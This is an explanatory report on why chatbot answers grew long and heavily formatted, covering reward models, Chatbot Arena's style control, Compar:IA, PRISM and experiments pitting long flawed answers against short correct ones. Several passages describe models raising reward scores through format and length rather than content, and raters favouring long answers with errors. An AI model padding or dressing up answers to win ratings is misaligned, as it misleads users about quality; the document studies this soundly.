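# Length and formatting in chatbot answers: how they became what raters expect

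## The chatbot answer style and three explanations of its origin

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions using large language models, which are programs that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Many of their answers are long, are divided into sections with headings and lists, put key phrases in bold and end with a cautious summary. People who compare answers often choose answers in this style, but whether their choices created it is an open question.

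Suppose someone asks whether tomatoes belong in the fridge. A plain answer, made up for illustration, takes two sentences:

> Tomatoes are best kept on the counter until they ripen, because cold dulls their flavour. Ripe ones will keep in the fridge for a few more days.

The same advice in the manner of a chatbot, also made up, could look like this:

> #### How to Store Tomatoes
>
> - **Unripe tomatoes:** Keep them on the counter, because cold dulls their flavour.
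> - **Ripe tomatoes:** Move them to the fridge, where they will keep for a few more days.
>
> In summary, the best place to store tomatoes generally depends on how ripe they are, though results may vary.

A reader learns the same thing from both versions, but the chatbot version uses 51 words and the plain one uses 28. The last sentence of the chatbot version adds only caution.

### The conventions and how common they are

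The term "chatbot style" covers five conventions: greater length, headers, bullet lists, bold text and a closing summary hedged with words such as "generally" or "may". The headers, bullets and bold text come from markdown, plain-text marks (a number sign before a line, asterisks around a phrase) that a chat window displays as formatting.

Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted the formatting in ChatGPT's answers in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*. They asked 937 US adults to gather information from ChatGPT on one of six public topics, such as immigration or highway repair, and retrieved 747 usable conversations, nearly all with GPT-4o. The average answer contained 2.55 headings, 6.78 bullet points, 1.92 numbered points and 10.63 bold passages. Few participants can have asked for this formatting, since only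 19.1% used any of eight prompting strategies, and only some of those strategies were requests about style. However, the task was to collect points to share with neighbours, which invites lists, and conversations varied a great deal around the average. Casual questions may draw less formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes a long-running complaint among software developers that models answer even casual questions in bullet points, but the complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

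GPT-4o's successors did not all change in the same direction. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores three later ChatGPT models on a scale where GPT-4o is zero and a positive number means more of the trait.

| Trait | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5.1-Chat | GPT-5.3-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold and italic text | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| Structured formatting | 0.42 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| Verbosity | 0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 |

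GPT-5-Chat showed more of the style than GPT-4o, but the next model in the table showed much less of it than either, so the style does not increase with every release.

Models from different developers also differ. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, put 279 open-ended questions to 18 models, most of them small ones whose weights anyone can download. They removed any formatting requests from the questions, then measured how often two answers disagreed on whether to use a header at all. Two answers drawn at random from the whole collection disagreed 50.7% of the time, which implies that roughly half the answers had a header, since disagreement peaks at about 50% when the split is even. Two answers from the same model to the same question disagreed only 8.0% of the time, while answers from two different models disagreed 40.4% of the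 time, so header use depends largely on the model. Models were more alike in their use of lists, with two models disagreeing in 16.1% of cases. Between 2024 and 2026, that gap shrank by 39.8% across the five model families that the team followed, while the gap in length grew by 31.5%. An earlier comparison, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), also found clear differences between models in bold text, headers, numbering and bullets.

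Length is harder to judge than formatting, because some questions need a long answer. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 304 prompts that need only a few words in reply, such as the name of a capital city, a one-line command or "ok". They wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many extra characters a model's answer contained. The typical excess varied by an order of magnitude across 76 models. The team settled on the short answers through internal review, so the count measures surplus text but not whether readers would mind it.

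Longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, used GPT-4 as a judge and found that detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. But when they repeated the same answer three times, adding length but no information, it lost to the original. Human raters may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that extra length is only padding.

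There is no comparable figure for the hedged closing summary, so the belief that it is common rests on impression. Borisov and colleagues list hedging and generic caveats among the usual filler but don't count them. Qiu and colleagues counted courtesies at the end of answers, such as offers of further help, but not hedged summaries.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust a model until it predicts the next word or word fragment well across an enormous collection of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions reliably. Qiu and colleagues had to show such models three worked examples before each question, and still discarded between 9% and 24% of the output as irrelevant, unfinished or full of stray material, compared with under 4% for most finished assistants.

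Developers next train the model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a prompt with a good reply, and the model learns to imitate the reply's form, such as its use of headers, as well as its content. Qiu and colleagues studied two openly documented model lines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after every stage. Many of the differences between the two lines in formatting, openings and sign-offs became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. This suggests that the example answers helped shape each line's style, though the team measured how far apart the two lines were, not how heavily each one formatted. The example answers may also have reflected somebody's taste.

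The next step is to collect preference data, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. The people who compare or score answers are called raters. Some are paid annotators or crowdworkers, and others are visitors to public voting sites, the best known of which is Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how voting works there. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names.

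Preference data tend to favour the longer answer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160 across 49,865 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Some individual cases go the other way. Qiu and colleagues reproduce a long answer and a short one to a question about linear graphs in mathematics. The long answer has headers, bullets, bold text and a section titled "Conclusion", while the short one gives a wrong definition. Twenty-five annotators rated the short answer higher, with a mean of 3.92 out of 5 against 3.20 for the long one.

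Human judgments are slow and expensive, and training calls for a great many of them. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It gives each answer a score, and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, A should win about 73% of the time. Only the difference counts, so scores of 7 and 6 also give 73%, and equal scores give 50%. To train the reward model, developers adjust the scores so that the actual winners in the recorded choices become more probable. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the winner, which is 0.31 for a probability of 73% and 1.31 for 27%. The procedure does not distinguish between reasons for a choice.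 If answers with lists win more often than answers without them, and the reward model has no better way to account for this, lists will raise the score.

Leaderboards use the same formula, with a score for each model instead of each answer. The calculation can also include differences in length and formatting. When LMSYS, the research organization behind Chatbot Arena, added these in *Does style matter?*, the ranking of models changed.

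The last stage is preference training, which is any method that adjusts a model towards preferred answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, without a separate reward model. The stages after supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 less alike in their use of headers but more alike in how densely they used lists.

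Zhang and colleagues point out that a small group of raters stands in for everyone who will use the product, and that the reward model only approximates those raters' opinions. They add that a model can raise its score more easily by changing an answer's format than by improving its content, so training can turn a modest preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Once the developer releases the model, the public reads its answers, and some of those readers later rate the next model's answers.

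### Three explanations and what each predicts

Raters clearly tend to pick the longer answer, but this does little to settle where the style came from, because we would expect it under any of three different explanations.

According to the taste explanation, people like long, well-divided answers for reasons unrelated to chatbots, and developers have given them what they like. If so, people who have never used a chatbot should share the preference, and models should not use the style more than raters want. Suppose that raters who see two otherwise equal answers choose the one with bullets 55% of the time, a score difference of only 0.2 in the Bradley-Terry model, while a model uses bullets in 95% of its answers. That gap could suggest that taste alone doesn't explain the habit, but it could also arise because a developer who set out to please the majority every time would use bullets every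 time. Raters' preferences may also depend on the question, since they may want bullets for a packing list and dislike them in a letter of condolence. A better test is to remove some of the formatting from a model's actual answers and ask raters which version they prefer for the same question. If they prefer the reduced version, the model uses more formatting than they want.

According to the training explanation, the style is largely an artifact of data and method. It could come from the example answers, from errors in the reward model, or from preference training, which may push a rewarded trait further than raters want. If so, models should show traits that raters do not reward, or show rewarded traits to excess. Differences between models offer some weak evidence for this explanation. If a single public taste alone determined the style, it would be odd for two assistants to differ in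 whether they use headers on 40% of answers to the same questions, or for ChatGPT to become so much terser between GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5.1-Chat. The evidence is weak because developers also hire different raters and collect judgments on different prompts, and a company can decide to change its house style. Still, it suggests that decisions inside companies account for a good part of what readers see.

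The loop explanation adds feedback over time. Models with the style reach the public, and people read thousands of their answers and come to see the look as a sign of competence. Those people then reward it when they rate the next generation of models. This predicts that raters' standards shift towards the style as their exposure grows, where exposure is how much a person has used or read chatbots before judging an answer. There is some evidence that standards can change. Chen and colleagues found that Arena voters became harsher over time about models that had not changed, although in 2024 their choices between two such models showed no trend. Harsher voting may mean that people want better answers, but it doesn't show that they want more bullet points. The loop also cannot fully explain the style's origin, since something else had to put it into the early models.

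All three explanations could be true. People may already have had a mild liking for organized answers, training may have strengthened the style, and readers may since have grown used to the stronger version. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not evidence against the other two, and the informative results are those that would count against a particular explanation. If people who had never used a chatbot were indifferent to the style, it could not have started with taste. If newcomers and heavy users made the same choices, the loop would explain little.

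## How style control measures what voters reward

A vote on Chatbot Arena records which answer won, but not why. The winner may have been more accurate, longer, or easier to scan, and these qualities often occur together. In August 2024 LMSYS published style control, a method for estimating how much of a model's score is associated with the appearance of its answers. Several other voting sites have since adopted versions of it.

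### Adding style to the regression

Arena calculates its ordinary ranking with a logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting an outcome with two possible values. Each vote supplies one row of data, with a column for every model. The row has a 1 for the model on the left of the screen, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if the right model won. The regression estimates the models' Bradley-Terry scores from these rows.

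Style control adds four columns to each row. They hold the differences between the two answers in:

- length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes
- number of headers
- number of bold passages
- number of list items

With model A on the left and model B on the right, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + a × length + b × headers + c × bold + d × lists)

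The regression estimates the style coefficients, a to d, together with the model scores. A positive length coefficient means longer answers tend to win even after the regression accounts for which models wrote them. Each model's score now estimates how it would do against opponents whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

The regression can separate the effect of length from the quality of the model because no model always writes at the same length. Suppose models A and B meet in a thousand battles, Arena's term for comparisons. A's answer is much longer than B's in some battles, and about the same length or shorter in others. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. It then applies the length coefficient to the usual length gap between the two models and subtracts the result from A's advantage.

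LMSYS does not use the plain difference in tokens. It divides the difference by the total:

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

A reader would hardly notice a 20-token difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but the same difference makes a 40-token answer twice as long as a 20-token one. The formula divides the difference by the combined length of the two answers, which gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for the first pair and 20/60, or about 0.33, for the second. The second difference therefore counts 17 times as much.

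As LMSYS printed it, the same formula often measures whether an answer uses a formatting feature, not how heavily. If one answer has bold text and the other has none, the result is 1 whether the first has one bold phrase or fifteen.

The last step expresses each of the four features in standard deviations, a measure of how widely a set of values spreads. Each coefficient then describes what happens when two answers differ by one standard deviation in that feature, so the coefficients for length and headers can be compared.

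### What the 2024 votes showed

Length had by far the largest coefficient. LMSYS also ran the regression with only the formatting features and with only length.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models have equal scores and their answers have the same formatting but differ in length by one standard deviation, the longer answer should win about 56% of the time, which is sigmoid(0.249). The same calculation gives about 51% for lists and headers and just over 50% for bold text. An answer that is one standard deviation ahead on all four features should win about 58% of the time.

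A 56% chance of winning can affect a model's rank because leading models often have close scores. On the usual rating scale, where a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, a coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points. LMArena, the company that took over the site from LMSYS, later released the leaderboard's code as *Arena-Rank*. In its sample ranking, based on votes from 2025, 45 points separate first place from fourth.

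The effect of style control on the 2024 ranking was easiest to see at sixth place, which five models shared before the adjustment. Arena let models tie when the votes did not show which was better.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
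| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. With style control applied to a subset of harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini, another small, cheap model, fell from 5th to 13th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. The newest version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT stayed first in every variant. Llama 3.1 405B kept its overall rank, although LMSYS's summary lists it among the models that rose substantially.

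Controlling for formatting alone moved GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length alone, even though the formatting coefficients are small. The difference was larger for Claude 3 Opus, which rose from 16th to 14th when the regression included only length and to 8th when it included only formatting. This happens partly because the formatting coefficients grow when length is left out, since they then capture some of length's effect. The change in a model's score also depends on how heavily it formats its answers, so a small coefficient can still produce a sizable change for a model that formats nearly everything.

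### Sentiment control and the current leaderboard

In April 2025 the Arena team extended the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues counted emojis and had a Gemini model sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral tone had one of −0.026. The emoji coefficient was −0.004, so emojis had almost no effect once the regression controlled for tone, length and formatting. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

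The team also published win rates for each pair of tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These gaps look much larger than the coefficients suggest, but the win rates do not control for other differences between the answers. If the best models are also cheerful, or if cheerful answers are longer, the win rates for tone partly reflect model quality or length. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and like it when it does.

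The coefficient for length was 0.238, nearly the same as in 2024. If the loop explanation is right, the coefficient should rise over time, but these two readings show no increase. Eight months on one site is a weak test, especially since the models had changed and the regression had new features.

Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default, apparently in May 2025, two months before the first entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. That August, it removed style control from its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style had different effects there, and said it would study them. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases in votes it had begun collecting inside ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. According to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, the default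 text ranking still used style control on 28 October 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon (High) led it.

### Length on other voting sites

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, built a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare the model they are talking to with another one. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the one on the right, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. The remaining votes were losses or ties.

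These are raw win rates, so they include any advantage the wordier models have for reasons other than length. A gap of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, is also very large. The figures are not comparable with Arena's 56%, which refers to a smaller gap between models of equal strength.

Scale AI also ran its own version of style control, using the raw differences in token count and number of markdown elements. A gap between 20 and 40 tokens therefore counts the same as a gap between 500 and 520. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Both models tended to write long answers. Controlling for markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th. Scale had obtained o3's answers through OpenAI's API, where the model did not consistently use markdown, so plain formatting may partly explain its low rank.

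Scale also included the time an answer took to load in its regression, and found that users tended to prefer slower answers. Scale doubts that anyone enjoys waiting and guesses that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but it adds that slow answers may have something else in common that the regression leaves out. Every style coefficient could likewise reflect something left out of the regression.

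Length coefficients from two specialised sites differ by more than a factor of two. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web and found a coefficient of 0.334, which implies that the longer answer wins 58% of the time under the same conditions as before. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to judge answers to questions about scientific literature. Its 20,832 votes gave a coefficient of 0.141, which implies that the longer answer wins about 54% of the time.

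Zhao and colleagues conclude that SciArena has less length bias and yields more reliable preferences. Length may well have swayed the researchers who voted on SciArena less, but the two sites differ in other ways. SciArena told its models to write plain text and used a second model to remove any remaining markdown, so longer answers there don't also have more headers and bullets. The coefficients also depend on how much answers vary. If a site's answers all have similar lengths, one standard deviation is a small difference, and the coefficient can be small even when its voters like length as much as voters elsewhere do.

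The effect of length also depends on the question. Within Search Arena, the length coefficient was 0.156 for simple factual lookups, less than half its overall value. A person who wants a date or an address has little use for a long answer. Differences in what people asked could therefore explain part of the gap between the two sites, although SciArena's questions were mostly requests for explanations and overviews, where extra detail should be welcome.

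Citations give better evidence that the researchers judged differently from the public. Miroyan and colleagues found that public voters on Search Arena rewarded citations that supported a claim (coefficient 0.285) and irrelevant ones (0.273) almost equally. The researchers voting on SciArena rewarded supporting citations (0.155) but penalized those that were irrelevant or contradicted the answer (−0.154). An AI model classified the citations in both studies, and Search Arena's estimate is based on only about 800 conversations.

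### What French voters rewarded

The largest recent analysis comes from Compar:IA, a voting site the French government runs. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined 137,293 votes in French that had a clear winner. One of the three researchers works for Compar:IA. They measured only the text a voter had seen before voting, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards.

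The table shows their results as the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. An even chance has odds of 1 to 1, so a 10% increase in the odds gives 1.1 to 1, or a 52% chance.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
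| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

The last column uses somewhat fewer votes and limits the influence of extreme cases, but these changes explain little of the drop in the figure for bold text. When the team applies the same treatment to formatting alone, that figure is 20.4%. The 1.7% for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Vocabulary was more strongly associated with winning than any feature in the table. Answers with more varied wording within each stretch of 50 words had 16.8% higher odds of winning.

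Bold text seems to matter more here than length, the reverse of Arena's result. But Zilinskas and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly, because they standardised the raw difference between two answers, while Arena standardised the relative difference. In their data, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among answers of below-average length, but by only 6.3% among longer ones. A few hundred extra tokens change a short answer proportionally more than a long one. Arena's formula accounts for this, while a single coefficient for the raw difference averages the effect across short and long answers.

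The table below collects the length estimates with the scales they use.

| Site | Estimate for length | How the study measured length |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | Relative difference, per standard deviation |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 | 0.238 | Same method, with tone and emojis added |
| Search Arena | 0.334 | Arena's relative difference |
| SciArena | 0.141 | Arena's type of regression, on answers without markdown |
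| Compar:IA | +8.3% odds (a coefficient of 0.080) | Plain difference, per standard deviation, with 12 other features |
| SEAL Showdown | 20% and 67% wins | Raw win rates at a gap of 2,000 tokens |

The French votes also show that the reward for formatting varies with the situation. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 30.1% in conversations with a single question, but by 7.4% when people had exchanged several messages before voting. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have had different questions or habits. Bold text was associated with winning in eight of nine types of task, most strongly in requests for advice (38.9%). The exception was translation, where the estimate was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The team sorted the tasks by keywords and never checked the sorting, so these differences are only suggestive. Still, they fit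 the idea that people's formatting preferences depend on the question, in which case a single fixed style would match those preferences poorly.

Adjusting the ranking for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, which applied style control by default, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

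Style was much less useful for predicting individual votes. A regression using only formatting and model identity predicted the winner in 63.5% of the battles it was fitted to. Adding length raised this to 63.7%, and adding language raised it to 64.2%. A small effect on each vote can still move a model far in the ranking, because its score averages thousands of votes and many rivals have similar scores.

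### Why a style coefficient is not a taste for style

All of these studies are observational. They compare answers that happened to differ in style, and such answers usually differ in other ways too. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works through the problem step by step will write a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. If voters choose that answer because it is correct, the regression will attribute the win to its length.

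A made-up calculation shows how large this error could be. Suppose that voters hardly care about length, with a true coefficient of 0.05, but care a good deal about completeness, with a coefficient of 0.4. Suppose also that length and completeness have a correlation of 0.5. A regression that includes length but not completeness would then report a length coefficient of roughly:

0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.25

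This matches Arena's result almost exactly, even though these voters barely notice length. Real voters could just as well respond strongly to length, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which is true. Including each model's identity in the analysis does not solve the problem, because the same model can answer one question thoroughly and the next thinly.

The features also overlap. In the LMSYS regressions, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was added, and the one for bold text fell from 0.056 to 0.019. The length coefficient barely changed when formatting was added. This is probably because long answers contain more of everything, so a regression that includes lists but not length attributes some of the effect of length to lists. The French estimates shrink in the same way from one column to the next. Some mixture of length and formatting goes with winning,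 but how much is attributed to each feature depends on which features the analyst included.

Some of the raw pattern also comes from differences between models. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for which model wrote each answer, their estimate for bold text fell from 29.1% to 11.0%. Popular models tend to use more bold text, so a good part of its apparent advantage comes from the models. Across all 116 models, the correlation between heavier formatting and unadjusted rating was 0.60. Formatting may win votes that the content would not have won, or better models may also organise their answers better, in which case style control removes part of what makes them good.

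If the adjustment removed only superficial advantages, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that involve no voting. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven such tests, including a composite index from the research group Epoch AI and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means two rankings have the same order and 0 means they are unrelated.

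| Test | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven tests. None of the drops was large enough to rule out chance, so the result does not show that style control makes a ranking better or worse at measuring ability. Five of the tests covered only 10 to 17 models each, and the Epoch index had no matching entry for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, the two models whose positions changed most on the public leaderboard. Tests of hard science and mathematics also measure only part of what makes a good answer to an everyday question in French.

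Style coefficients are therefore weaker evidence about the origin of the chatbot style than their precision suggests. They show that voters on several sites, in at least two languages, tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers even when the regression controls for which model wrote them, but we would expect that under any of the three explanations.

### The case for publishing both rankings

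Since neither ranking is clearly the right one, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that voting sites publish both. Readers can then compare a model's two positions to see how much its standing depends on presentation. A company feeding a model's output into other software has no use for bold text, so it may care more about the adjusted position. Someone choosing a chatbot to talk to may want to know which answers people preferred as they appeared on the screen.

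A single adjusted ranking also hides the choice of which features to adjust for. On the French site, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th after adjusting for formatting alone, and by 33 places in the fuller analysis, which also adjusted for length and language. Both count as style control. A site could keep adding features until the ranking looked plausible. GPT-5.3's rise to first place shows why this is tempting, since many people would expect it to rank near the top. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore want sites to fix the list of features in advance and to say that adjusting for length may also remove some of the effect of completeness.

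The regressions cannot establish whether formatting itself wins votes. Finding out would require the test described earlier, in which people judge the same answer with and without its formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment.

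## Why people favour long and formatted answers

People who pick the longer of two answers may have learned more from it, and people who pick an answer with headings and bullets may have found it easier to read. Or they may take length and layout as signs of a good answer without checking whether it is good. All three reasons would produce the same votes, so a model that wins votes with long answers may be giving people extra content they want or just padding.

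These reasons also bear on where the chatbot style came from. People wanted information and readable pages long before chatbots existed, so usefulness and readability both fit the taste explanation. But people have to learn to treat a certain look as a sign of quality. They may have learned this from textbooks and official reports, or from chatbots, as the loop explanation holds.

### How to tell the reasons apart

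If people prefer long answers for their extra content, that preference should depend on what the extra words say. A long answer that repeats itself should do no better than a short one, and a short correct answer should beat a long one full of mistakes. The preference should also weaken when a question needs only a brief reply, as it did for factual lookups on Search Arena.

If people favour long, formatted answers because they are easier to read, they should rate an answer with headings and lists higher than the same words without them, and should find or remember its facts more easily. Readability explains a preference for formatting better than a preference for length, since a longer text takes more time to read.

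If people use length and layout as signs of quality, we would expect them to credit long answers with strengths that length can't supply, such as accuracy. We would also expect people who can check an answer to be harder to sway. Votes might also depend on things unrelated to the wording, such as how the text arrives on the screen.

### Human comparisons before ChatGPT

Paid raters favoured longer texts two years before ChatGPT came out. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used an early form of RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. About 70% of the time, raters preferred the largest model's summaries to those written by the people who had posted. The model had learned to write longer summaries, and when the team adjusted for length, the figure fell to about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of the model's lead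 over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

These differences were small by chatbot standards. The human summaries in the dataset ran from 24 to 48 tokens, and at that size an extra phrase usually adds a fact. In one post, the author wanted advice about a first date at the beach. The author's own summary left out that the date was the next day and that the couple would cycle there, but the trained model's summary included both. Raters also scored summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the trained models' advantage was clearest in coverage. Raters probably favoured longer summaries partly because they contained more of the post.

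The researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it, and they trained the raters to apply that standard. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The raters' choices therefore reflect their instructions as well as their own taste.

A later project on summarising whole books, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), told raters to judge how well each summary used its own length. A 200-token summary could not win merely by containing more than a 100-token one. With this instruction, length had no significant effect on judged quality. The texts and length limits also differed from those in the Reddit study, so the instruction may not be the whole reason, but the result suggests that raters can set length aside when asked to.

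The raters in the Reddit study could not have learned their preference for length from ChatGPT, so at least a mild form of it existed before ChatGPT. Neither project tested layout, because short plain-text summaries have no headings or bullets.

### What PRISM participants rewarded

The most detailed evidence on how ordinary users rate length comes from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT became available. Only 10% of participants said they were not familiar with language models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 of these answers, rated by 1,396 people in 35 countries. It compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for the model and the answer's position on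 the screen.

Of the 12 text features measured, length had the largest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, while one with a standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.93 points higher. Answers closer in meaning to the prompt scored 3.69 points higher, and those with refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI" scored 2.14 points lower. These differences are modest compared with the gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation, which was typically 52 points. Together, the features, the model and the answer's position accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings within conversations.

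The reward for length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of extra length in the prompt, and was 1.68 points higher when the topic was controversial. People who write long requests or ask about disputed subjects usually need fuller replies, so this pattern fits the idea that people value the content. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the longer one still tended to score higher, by 1.84 points per standard deviation.

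Participants also rated their favourite answer on seven qualities after the conversation ended. Longer answers scored slightly higher for being "factual and informative" (0.09 standard deviations). This is weak evidence that people mistake length for accuracy, because participants gave one rating for both qualities, and a longer answer will usually be more informative whether or not it is more factual. Answers with more lists and headings scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.07) and creativity (0.06). The helpfulness result makes sense if formatting makes answers easier to read, but it is hard to see why a bulleted list would make an answer more creative. People may rate every quality of an answer higher once they like it.

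Before their first conversation, participants said how much each quality mattered to them. Chen and colleagues matched each quality with one text feature, such as factual accuracy with names and numbers. On average, they found almost no link between how much participants valued a quality and how much credit they gave the matching feature. An increase of one standard deviation in a quality's relative importance raised the reward for that feature by 0.09 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

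Part of the problem was that most of these text features were poor measures of what participants perceived. Answers with more names and numbers, for instance, hardly seemed more factual to readers. The team therefore measured each quality by how other participants had rated the model on it, and found a link between people's stated priorities and their ratings. People who put a high priority on creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. Even so, a person's stated priorities were little help in predicting how much they would reward length.

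Asking people to explain a particular choice did not help much either. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was helpful had usually also rated it as helpful, but giving this reason was only weakly associated with the answer's measured length. If length had made an answer seem more helpful, a participant could truthfully call it helpful without mentioning length. Interviews are therefore unlikely to settle whether raters value content or judge by appearance, and experiments that change the answers are better suited to the question.

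### Long answers with deliberate mistakes

One such experiment, in Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023), varied the length and accuracy of answers. The researchers had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, and others contained factual errors or bad spelling and grammar. GPT-4 wrote each kind at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

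Some of the major errors were obvious. For example, one reply about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a made-up practice that combined yoga with playing the flute.

The judges were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts and two AI models. The experts each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the topics. Wu and Aji converted the choices into ratings on the scale that Arena uses, with a starting value of 1,000.

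| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 | 782 |

The crowdworkers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the long answer should win about 58% of the time. Experts preferred the short correct answer, which should win about 69% of the time based on their ratings. Both AI judges also preferred the short correct answer to the long one with major errors, but they preferred a long answer with about three minor errors to a short correct one.

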